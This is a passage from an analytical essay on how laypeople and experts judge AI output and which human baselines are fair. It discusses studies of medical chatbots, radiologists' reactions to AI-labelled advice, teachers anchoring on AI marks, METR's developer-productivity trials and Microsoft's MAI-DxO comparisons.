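Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. A reader can look up a claim on the page, but she will notice a missing warning only if she knows it belonged there. Participants gave GPT-3's inaccurate answers 3.77 out of 5 for being complete and satisfactory, slightly more than they gave the doctors' answers. Those ratings can only have measured whether the answers felt complete. Someone who reads only the English version of a Chinese article also cannot tell that the translator left out a paragraph.

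People can also be too harsh. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them based on the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. People who had first watched the model make predictions, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen it perform, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They seem to have forgiven a person's errors more easily than a machine's.

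Laypeople overtrust and overreact for the same reason: they respond to the errors they can see. A user may stop trusting a chatbot on every subject after it gets the capital of Australia wrong, but keep trusting one that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction. The errors laypeople notice are a poor sample of the errors that matter, so their trust doesn't closely track the rate of serious errors.

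### Members of the public using chatbots for medical decisions

Judging a finished answer is simpler than what most users do, which is to explain a problem, read several replies and make a decision. Bean and colleagues tested the whole process with 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search and their own knowledge.

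The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario, and much of that success disappeared on the way to the participant's answer:

| At least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
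| Named in the participant's final answer | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did equally badly at choosing what to do next, with about 43% choosing correctly. The models on their own had managed only 56% on that question, so it would be wrong to call them expert-level at triage and blame the users for the poor results.

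The first loss in the table came mostly from missing information. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read, 16 began with only some of the relevant details, and in seven of those the user supplied more later. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, and got narrow replies. A doctor would have asked about the stiff neck. The model didn't have to ask when it was given the full scenario, and the same is true of GDPval's fully specified tasks.

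The second loss is more directly relevant to whether laypeople can recognise good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' own judgement added less than five percentage points.

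Other ways of testing the models would not have revealed this. A model could score above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated users identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, and their results on a scenario did not predict how real people did on it.

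The participants were not ill, and the scenarios described mostly common conditions. Newer models may ask better questions and offer fewer wrong suggestions. That would reduce both losses and help patients, but it would not make them better at judging the advice.

### Experts who cannot identify AI work either

Defenders of lay judgement can reply that experts do no better. Ramos reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI work from human work, and in 17 of them the researchers concluded that people could not do so reliably. Many of the participants were specialists. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly identified the authorship of manuscripts in their own field 54% of the time. Psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell an AI's advice from other experts' advice, and medical students and physicians did no better than chance at spotting AI-written exam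 questions.

There are exceptions. Two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and two expert poets both recognised an AI's poem. Ramos may understate the strength of such cases because he calculates uncertainty from the number of judges rather than the number of judgements. By this method, even a perfect score from two judges has a confidence interval that reaches down to 34%, so it could never count as better than chance.

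The more basic problem with this reply, which Turing tests share, is that spotting a machine is different from spotting an error. If a surgeon can't tell an AI's manuscript from a colleague's, both may be sound, with no errors for him to miss. The experts in *EduPanel* are better evidence for the defenders, because they were looking for mistakes and still missed most of them. That result weakens the case for relying on a single expert, but it strengthens the case for laypeople only if they would have caught as many mistakes.

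### Helping laypeople to check

Laypeople may judge better with help. Internet search seems useful, given the control group's results in Bean and colleagues' study, and Judge Wang's review of citations shows how much a reader can establish by opening the sources. Having the system do the searching isn't enough. Command R+ searches online before it answers, but its users named no more relevant conditions than the other chatbot users did.

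Some people invent their own checks. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study held back a symptom and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested. Others steered the model away from a mistake. A designer could build these sensible tactics into a product, for instance by having the system list which facts would change its advice. A trial would have to test whether ordinary users would then catch more serious errors.

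Pooling many lay opinions is another option, but it only helps if laypeople are more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose 101 people judge independently which of two answers is safer, and each has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. If a smooth but unsafe answer lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time, and adding more people will make it even more likely to be wrong.

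An experiment could settle much of this by separating fluency from accuracy, which tend to be mixed together in real answers. Researchers would establish which of a current system's answers contain serious errors, including missing warnings, using outcomes where they exist. An editor would write a polished and a clumsy version of each answer without changing its content. Domain experts, and laypeople with and without a particular aid, would say which answers they would act on, without knowing who wrote them.

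The test should compare the groups by the share of serious errors they catch and the share of sound answers they reject. If laypeople with the aid came close to the experts on both, there would be a good case for letting them judge that kind of work. If they caught errors mainly in the clumsy versions, their approval of a polished system would be weak evidence that it is safe to use.

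## Do experts judge AI fairly?

Measuring lay judges against experts assumes that the experts are fair. A fair judge's verdict matches the quality of the work and doesn't depend on who or what produced it. Experts might reject sound work because a machine did it, or let a machine's mistake stand when they would have corrected a colleague's.

### Radiologists and advice labelled as AI

Researchers can isolate the effect of a label by putting different labels on the same work. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do as AI say*, with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The second group often looks at chest X-rays but has less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was correct for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants read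 that it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Participants rated the advice on a seven-point scale and gave their own diagnosis.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating when the label named a human | +0.53 | +0.22 (could be chance) |
| Change in rating when the advice was wrong | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
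| Rejected the wrong advice both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Diagnosed all eight cases correctly | 13.0% | 3.9% |

For radiologists, the label mattered about half as much as whether the advice was right. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists were averse to AI advice, but their data don't firmly support this. The label's effects on the two groups differ by 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22. If the label affected both groups equally, a difference at least this large would still turn up about one time in six.

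Labeling the advice as coming from AI or from a colleague had no detectable effect on anyone's diagnoses. The radiologists rated AI advice lower but apparently relied on it about as much as on a colleague's. Wrong advice misled both the radiologists and the other physicians, whatever its label. The table implies that radiologists overcame it in about half of the cases and the other physicians in about 38%. A hospital that surveyed these radiologists would have found them wary of AI and might have assumed that they would catch its errors.

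The physicians did the task online with no patient at risk, and the sample leaned towards less experienced physicians, so senior radiologists in a real clinic may check advice more carefully.

### The follow-up that found no aversion

Two years later, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues reused the same cases with 106 radiologists and 117 other physicians (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 2023). This time, all the advice was correct, and some of it came with arrows pointing to the relevant part of the X-ray.

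This time the label made almost no difference to the ratings. Radiologists rated AI advice 0.02 points higher than human advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower. These detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that physicians rated AI advice higher. Across both groups, physicians were more likely to give the correct diagnosis when the advice carried the AI label. But every suggestion was correct, so physicians only had to agree to be right, and the result shows more willingness to accept the AI's advice rather than better diagnosis. Radiologists also felt more confident in their own diagnoses after AI advice. Gaube and colleagues suggest that they may have seen the AI as an independent check that used a different method from theirs.

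The aversion may have disappeared because physicians in the second study did not see the AI make mistakes. Both studies included correct advice without arrows. When this advice was labelled as coming from AI, physicians rated it 4.96 on average in the first study and 5.28 in the second. When it was labelled as human, the averages were 5.28 and 5.26. So the human adviser's ratings were nearly the same in both studies, and the AI's ratings were lower only among physicians who had also received wrong advice from it. This fits the finding of Dietvorst and colleagues that people forgive a person's errors more easily than a machine's. It could also explain why the first study found the clearest aversion among radiologists, who were better at noticing wrong advice.

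The comparison isn't randomised, and opinions of AI could have shifted in two years, although Gaube and colleagues found nothing in the physicians' attitudes or knowledge of AI that would explain the change. The first study's data could provide a better test, because the cases came in random order. If errors caused the aversion, a physician's ratings of the AI should have dropped after they saw its first wrong suggestion, not before.

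### Why an expert might be too harsh

There is surprisingly little evidence that self-interest changes experts' verdicts on AI, though they have obvious reasons to resist a machine that does their work. It may threaten their income, and they may not enjoy seeing software match a skill they spent ten years acquiring. In the second study, Gaube and colleagues asked physicians how strongly they identified with their profession, and the answers did not predict how they rated the advice. Physicians with a better opinion of AI, on a scale that included whether it threatened their careers, gave slightly higher ratings. But this result combines ratings of all the advice, including advice labelled as human. To show that self-interest makes experts unfair to AI, researchers would have to find that the AI label lowers ratings more among experts who feel threatened. Professional loyalty also seems to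 have little effect when judges can't see the source, since the law professors in the Stanford study preferred AI answers to their colleagues'.

A simpler explanation is that experts trust themselves too much. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that laypeople generally gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on such advice less than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people in an online fact-checking experiment gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, and attribute much of this to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement. If experts are more confident in their judgement than other people, they should discount AI predictions even more. An overconfident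 expert would also discount a colleague's advice, so hiding whether advice came from an AI wouldn't make her judge it more fairly.

Experts may also apply a standard that is too high to be useful. Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, studied people who judge competitions. Experts gave lower ratings than intermediates or novices did. Expertise made judges more accurate about high-level competitors but less accurate about low-level ones. Larson and Billeter's explanation is that experts come to see near-ideal performance as normal, and then find it harder to tell apart performances that fall well below it. A concert pianist, for example, may hear two beginners as equally bad when an intermediate student can tell that one is better.

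Their competitors were human, but if AI work affects experts the same way, they would judge a system best when it is close to expert level. They would then complement lay judges well, since crowd workers became less useful as machine translation improved. Experts would be worse at telling whether a weak system had improved. Their severity is a problem mainly when they grade only the AI's work, because they would mark down human work too.

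Experts can also give too much weight to errors that no colleague would make. If a human lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, the reader will suspect dishonesty and doubt the rest of the brief. The same inference is weaker for a language model, which can invent a citation on one page and summarise a statute correctly on the next. But strange errors can be especially dangerous, because professions designed their checks to catch human mistakes. Before anyone used chatbots, a busy judge had little reason to wonder whether a cited case existed. It seems fairest to weigh a strange error by the harm it would cause and the chance that someone would catch it, however foolish it looks.

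### Teachers who left a wrong mark in place

Experts can also be too easily led. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* collects experiments in which experts showed the same biases as novices. Estate agents, like students, stayed too close to the first figure they saw, and expert software testers tended to choose tests to confirm what they already believed. An AI system's verdict could sway an expert as the first figure swayed the estate agents, especially if she sees it before forming her own view.

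Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list that stated which answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI system. In the harsh version four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the fair one:

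| Mark the teachers saw | Average distance when a colleague gave it | Average distance when an AI gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the error 22% larger, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and locations. The raw averages differ by about 14%. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one of the researchers' universities, describes this as teachers being less likely to correct the mark, but the experiment measured how much of the error remained, not how many teachers corrected it.

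The error that teachers left in place under either label is more worrying. The harsh mark was three points too low, and the list in front of the teachers showed the correct mark. On average, they still left nearly half of the error when they thought a colleague had made it and slightly more than half when they thought an AI had. The experiment had no group that graded the work without first seeing a mark, so we don't know how much of the remaining error was caused by seeing one. Teachers may also have left the lenient mark alone for other reasons, such as reluctance to give a student 2 out of 10.

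Goulas and colleagues think teachers took the AI's strictness as a sign of competence, but their data make this hard to accept. They attribute most of the effect in the harsh version to teachers perceiving higher ability under the AI label, yet they report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after seeing the mark and its source, and the researchers describe the analysis as suggestive.

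Goulas and colleagues also found the effect most clearly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Monash presents these teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. That is plausible, but some of the groups' estimates overlap, and the researchers advise caution about them. Still, the result gives no reason to think that familiarity with technology makes someone better at checking AI.

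### EduPanel's raters, who kept their own scores

The experts in *EduPanel* were much harder to influence. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored twelve teaching videos on ten criteria without help. They then saw an AI system's score and reasoning for each criterion, said how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had deliberately replaced 34 of the AI's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale. They later excluded eight of these as invalid, because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Among the other 26, the experts caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones.

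The raters rarely changed their own scores, whether the AI was right or wrong. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. A rater who left her score alone was keeping the judgement she had made before she saw the AI's, so the low revision rate does not mean that raters failed to act on errors they had noticed. The 12 raters made 312 ratings on the 26 valid planted errors. By the reported percentages, they changed about 66 of these ratings, and moved only about 11 towards the planted error. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that experts accept AI's mistakes. It is better evidence that people stick to scores they have already given, which can also stop them from learning from a system that is right.

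The order of events may explain why these raters resisted errors that the Greek teachers left uncorrected. The teachers saw the wrong mark before giving their own, whereas MYCIN's judges, like EduPanel's raters, had to give their own judgments first. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking for a colleague's opinion, while an automatic suggestion may reach them before they have looked properly. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish that the order matters, but asking experts to write down their own answer first takes little effort.

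Two groups can share a bias and still differ in accuracy, so Mizrahi's argument from experts' biases goes too far. He argues that an expert's opinion counts as evidence only if experts are reliable, and that neither their record nor any freedom from bias gives us reason to think they are. In Gaube and colleagues' study, wrong advice misled both the radiologists and the other physicians, but only 3% of the radiologists got half or more of their diagnoses wrong, compared with 28% of the others. A patient choosing between them would have good reason to choose a radiologist.

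### Experts' beliefs about AI and measured results

Software developers use AI tools daily and can run the code, which can help them judge the tools. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well developers judge the effect of such tools on their own speed. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before starting each task, they described it and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

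Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saves time. The developers' forecasts gave −24%. After the study, they estimated −20%. The measured value was +19%. In other words, a task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and developers who had just done the work believed it took about 80. Experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the design of the study, did even worse. They predicted time savings of 39% and 38%. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even the lower end contradicts what the developers believed.

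Using the tools did not correct the developers' mistake, probably because a developer knows roughly how long a task took with AI but not how long it would have taken without it. By Kahneman and Klein's account, intuition should be unreliable under these conditions, however much experience a person has. The developers misjudged time, but the trial doesn't show that they would also misjudge the quality of code.

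METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. From August 2025, 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR also had trouble finding people who would do half of their work without AI, and cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

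The missing tasks are probably ones where AI helps most, so the true savings could be larger than the estimates. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The first trial therefore doesn't prove that AI slows down experienced developers today. It still shows that people's reports of their own speed can be wrong by a wide margin, even about work they know well.

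Experts also underestimate AI. Before his match against Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He lost 4–1. Lee had good evidence for his forecast, because he could study the games in which AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui five months earlier. He may have judged those games correctly, but the program had improved since then, so his assessment of the old version was a poor guide to the one he faced.

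### What blinding removes and what it leaves

Blinding removes the effect of the label, whether it helps or hurts the AI. It would have prevented radiologists from rating AI advice lower and Greek teachers from treating a harsh mark from an AI more gently than one from a colleague. In both experiments, though, people made larger mistakes for reasons unrelated to the label. The physicians in Gaube and colleagues' study followed wrong advice from either source, and a blinded judge can find the same wrong answer just as plausible.

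Blinding also doesn't correct for gaps in the judges' knowledge. In one of *EduPanel*'s biology videos, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The copying happens before the division begins. All twelve raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video without the AI, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the error. The tester needed a biologist for this video. The raters had experience as teachers, but they were probably laypeople on much of the content, which covered physics, biology, mathematics and computer science.

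A taste that all the judges share is harder to detect because it makes them agree. The trained writers rejected AI passages, then preferred them once fine-tuning had changed the style. They may have been applying a sound standard, a fashion taught in writing programmes, or some of both. Agreement between graders, such as the 71% in GDPval, can't show which explanation is right.

Finally, judges may recognise a machine by its style, in which case they are no longer blind. Suppose they would prefer an AI system's work in half of all comparisons if they had no idea who wrote it. They recognise it in 40% of comparisons, and when they do, they choose it only 30% of the time. The system's win rate, with no ties, would be

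0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%

so it would appear worse than the humans it had equalled. If judges trusted machines more than people, the same leak would make it look better. Testers can ask judges to guess the source of each piece of work, as Brodeur and colleagues did. They shouldn't simply discard the comparisons where the guess was right, because a judge may have guessed "machine" after noticing that the work was bad.

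A blind test also can't show how experts will treat a system's work when they know it comes from AI. Doctors in a hospital will usually know. If they ignore the system's sound advice or fail to question its mistakes, patients will do worse than the hospital would expect from the blind scores. The hospital therefore needs both a blind test of the system's work and a test of how doctors use that work when it is labelled as AI.

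### An experiment to measure the rest

Researchers could build on the design used in *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026). The study asked 372 primary care physicians in Denmark to make decisions about written cases of possible urinary tract infection, before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. The signal was presented to some physicians as an AI prediction and to others as the result of a common dipstick test, and was equally accurate in both conditions. This design compares AI with a familiar instrument that doesn't compete with physicians for work, and shows how each physician's decision changes.

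To measure what blinding leaves, researchers would need cases whose outcomes they already know, such as scans of patients whom doctors later followed for two years. They would collect answers to these cases from an AI system and from qualified people, and use the outcomes to sort the sound answers from those with serious errors. An editor would prepare a second version of every answer in one common format and style, without changing its content. Specialists in the exact subject and other members of the same profession would each record their own answer, then accept or reject the ones they read. These comparisons would separate the influences:

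| Influence on the verdict | What the researchers would compare |
|---|---|
| Label | The same answer with an AI label and with a human label |
| Recognisable style | Unlabelled AI answers in their original wording and in the common format |
| Narrow specialism | Errors caught by specialists in the subject and by others in the profession |
| Shared taste | Sound AI answers and sound human answers that specialists reject, without labels and in the common format |

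Rewriting might improve any answer, so the researchers should subtract the change in the human answers before attributing the rest to style. The last comparison matters most. If specialists still rejected more of the AI's sound answers than of the human ones, they would be marking the AI down for content that the outcomes supported, such as an unusual but effective treatment. If they let through more of the AI's serious errors, they would be too lenient. The experiment couldn't separate taste from quality in fiction, which has no outcomes of this kind.

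It would take a lot of expert time. Suppose specialists reject 20% of sound human answers and 30% of sound AI answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 judgements of each kind of answer, and more if a few people made most of them. At an hour per judgement, roughly what a comparison took in GDPval, the last row of the table alone would require about 580 hours. Researchers could sensibly start with short diagnostic answers, because specialists can judge them in minutes and hospitals already hold the follow-up records.

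## Which human performance should count as the standard?

Even when the judge is perfectly fair, the choice of which human to compare an AI system with can decide the verdict. When Salinas and colleagues compared law professors with two AI systems, the best professor roughly matched the systems and the worst nearly always lost. A law school could therefore report that AI had matched its professors or far surpassed them, depending on which professor it picked. The term "qualified humans" is just as broad, covering everyone from a newly licensed doctor to the staff of a leading hospital.

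### Candidates for the standard

The lowest possible standard is the minimum for a licence, which society already accepts as enough to treat patients or draw up wills. Asking more of a machine can therefore seem unfair, particularly when a client cannot get a better human, but an AI system usually meets only the part of the minimum that an examination can test. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, says that AI now passes multiple-choice tests easily, but that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary", according to Lapid, in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*.

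The median doctor is a natural standard for a patient who has to see whichever doctor is on duty. But if a system at exactly that level replaced all doctors, patients whose doctors were better than the median would get worse care.

Google DeepMind researchers proposed a higher bar for the word "expert". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rank systems by how they compare with people:

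| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Morris and colleagues define "expert" as the 90th percentile of skilled adults. If the skilled adults are practising radiologists, nine in ten of them fall short of "expert" at their own job. For writing English, the paper counts everyone who is literate and fluent as skilled, and the 90th percentile of that group is probably a good amateur. A percentile therefore means little unless the tester says which group it refers to.

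The best individual human is a suitable standard for a claim that a machine has overtaken human ability. Feigenbaum chose members of the US National Academies as opponents for this reason, and AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol had the same appeal. But the best individual is a strange standard for everyday services, because hardly anyone can hire the best lawyer in the country.

Finally, the standard can be a group of people. Microsoft now defines "medical superintelligence" as outperforming the best human health systems in reasoning and coordination throughout a patient's care, according to VirasoroVirtual's *La IA de Microsoft acertó el 83% de casos médicos complejos* (2026). This is much harder than outperforming any single doctor, because a health system includes specialists, laboratories and colleagues who catch one another's mistakes.

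The most sensible standard for someone deciding whether to use a system is the human service it would replace. Two radiologists read each mammogram in ordinary Swedish screening, so a system that replaced both should match the pair. A clinic with one general practitioner should compare the system with that doctor, including her ability to refer patients elsewhere. People who would otherwise get no advice may reasonably accept a lower standard, but a vendor shouldn't call a system that meets only that standard expert-level.

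### One expert or a panel of three

Suppose three experts each give the right answer 80% of the time to questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority of them is right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Suppose three experts each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Their majority answer would be right 89.6% of the time, so an AI system that is right 85% of the time would be more accurate than each expert but less accurate than the panel. With five such experts, the majority would be right 94% of the time, so the standard also depends on the size of the panel.

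The panel's advantage depends on its members making different mistakes. Experts who trained at the same schools and read the same journals often make the same mistakes. Suppose the three give the same answer in half of all cases, chosen at random, and that answer is right 80% of the time. In the other half they answer independently, and the panel is right 89.6% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6% = 84.8%, which puts the AI slightly ahead.

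Errors can also coincide because some cases are harder for everybody. Suppose each expert is right 95% of the time on easy cases, which make up 70% of the total, and 45% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time overall.

| How the experts' errors are related | One expert | Panel of three | Result for an AI at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 89.6% | Beats the expert, loses to the panel |
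| Same answer in half of all cases | 80% | 84.8% | Beats the expert, about level with the panel |
| Concentrated in hard cases | 80% | 82.3% | Beats both |
| Always the same answer | 80% | 80% | Beats both |

On the hard cases the panel is right only 43% of the time, slightly less often than a single member, because voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. Real cases also seem to vary in difficulty. Among Elangovan and colleagues' X-rays, outside radiologists matched the answer key far more often when the panel was unanimous than when it had split three to two. A tester who wants a panel as the standard should therefore have the panel vote on the actual test cases, because calculating its score from its members' average accuracy would usually make it look too good.

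The calculation also ignores discussion among the doctors. A specialist who recognises a rare disease can persuade two colleagues who would otherwise have outvoted her, but a senior doctor can also talk two juniors out of the right answer.

An AI that is less accurate than a panel of experts can still improve the panel. If the AI's errors are independent of the experts', replacing one of the three experts with the AI raises the majority's accuracy from 89.6% to 91.2%.

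### How researchers choose and describe the humans

Many studies have no human baseline. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment*, a review of 71 studies, found only eight that compared AI with physicians directly. Where researchers do recruit people, the result is often hard to interpret. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) checked 115 human baselines against good practices drawn from measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support robust comparisons, although developers often use them to claim "super-human" performance. The shortcomings concern whom researchers recruit and how many, how much effort the participants make, and what researchers report.

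*AgentClinic*, a test in which language models diagnose a simulated patient through conversation, shows why a small sample of experts is a poor standard. Three physicians took the test under the same rules as the models and averaged 54%, give or take 28.5 points. That range (25.5% to 82.5%) contains the scores of eight of the eleven models. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 62.1%, but three physicians are too few to tell whether it was better than a typical doctor. A sample this small is even less useful for measuring a top percentile, because if a tester picks three doctors at random, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of them is in the top tenth of the profession.

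Recruiting more people helps only if they come from the right population. Testing a hundred medical students would measure students' performance precisely but wouldn't show how well experienced doctors perform. Effort matters too, because participants paid a flat fee per case have an incentive to rush, and tired or bored participants will do worse than they would with a real patient. Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers name the population they want to compare the AI with, recruit enough people from it, keep the questions, scoring and level of effort comparable, and publish the uncertainty along with the result.

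A reporting standard can at least make weak baselines visible. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what AI developers should disclose when they test whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological abilities. They cite Wei and colleagues for the complaint that developers claim scores "above human average" without defining whose average they mean. Under STREAM, a developer who uses a human baseline should describe:

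- who the people were and how the developer recruited them
- how well they performed, and how their test differed from the AI's
- how the developer got them to perform, which would cover such things as time, resources and incentives

Under STREAM, a developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, then offer and explain another comparison. The same guidance would work equally well for tests of legal or medical work. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could compare a model with three students working in a hurry, report this clearly, and still comply.

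### Microsoft's diagnostic system and its generalists

Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO shows the importance of equal conditions especially clearly, because its researchers published it twice with different rules for the physicians. In the MAI-DxO program, one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency.

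*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025, preprint) turns 304 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. The player starts with a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers each request. If the file lacks a test result, the model invents one consistent with the case, since "not available" would hint that the player was pursuing the wrong diagnosis. Another language model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct. In-house physicians checked 112 of these verdicts and disagreed with five, usually because they thought the scoring model was too strict.

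The 21 human players worked in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. They could not consult search engines, language models or any other outside source. The peer-reviewed version, which appeared in *Science* in October 2026, let physicians use textbooks and the internet, as Lapid reports for Reuters. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) gives the new scores:

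| | 2025 preprint | 2026 article, journal cases | 2026 article, emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' outside sources | None | Reference materials | Not reported |
| Physicians' accuracy | 19.9% | 36.1% | 46.8% |
| MAI-DxO's accuracy | 79.9% to 85.5%, depending on settings | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| MAI-DxO's score divided by the physicians' | 4.0 to 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

MAI-DxO's score on the journal cases barely changed, but its advantage fell from a factor of 4 to 2.3 because the humans did better. Reference materials probably explain much of their improvement, although the two versions may also differ in other ways. The baseline also depends on the cases. The journal chooses cases that are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients is healthy. The gap narrowed when the cases came from emergency admissions.

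Critics object to the choice of physicians. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted in 2025 that the generalists could not refer cases to specialists or ask colleagues. Allowing textbooks did not resolve this objection. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, citing TechCrunch, reports that specialists or medical teams usually handle such cases, and the 2026 comparison also left them out.

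Nori and colleagues anticipated both complaints. They barred search engines because they wanted to measure what physicians could do unaided, and physicians could have found the answers in the original cases online or seen the AI-written summaries that some search engines now show. They recruited generalists because the cases cover too many fields for any one specialist, and they call the physicians' score a first-order approximation. They also argue that frontier models combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth, and ask whether models should be compared with an individual physician or with a whole hospital team.

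Barring doctors from using search makes sense if the aim is to measure unaided ability, but patients care about how well their doctors do with reference material available. The defence of using generalists mostly concedes the critics' point, because the reason one doctor would struggle with these cases is also the reason hospitals don't leave such patients to one doctor. Beating individual generalists does not meet Microsoft's own definition of medical superintelligence.

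A fairer test would let a generalist begin each case and then refer it to a specialist of her choice, as she would at work. The hospitals that treated the original patients can't provide the baseline, because a case needs a diagnosis to be published in the journal. Somebody had already solved nearly every published case, so scoring hospital teams on them would make the teams look almost infallible.

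### Time, money and practice in the same study

Nori and colleagues gave the physicians and the AI the same rules, but an incentive to work quickly disadvantaged only the physicians. Although they set no time limit, they asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. In practice, a doctor with a baffling patient might think about the case for days.

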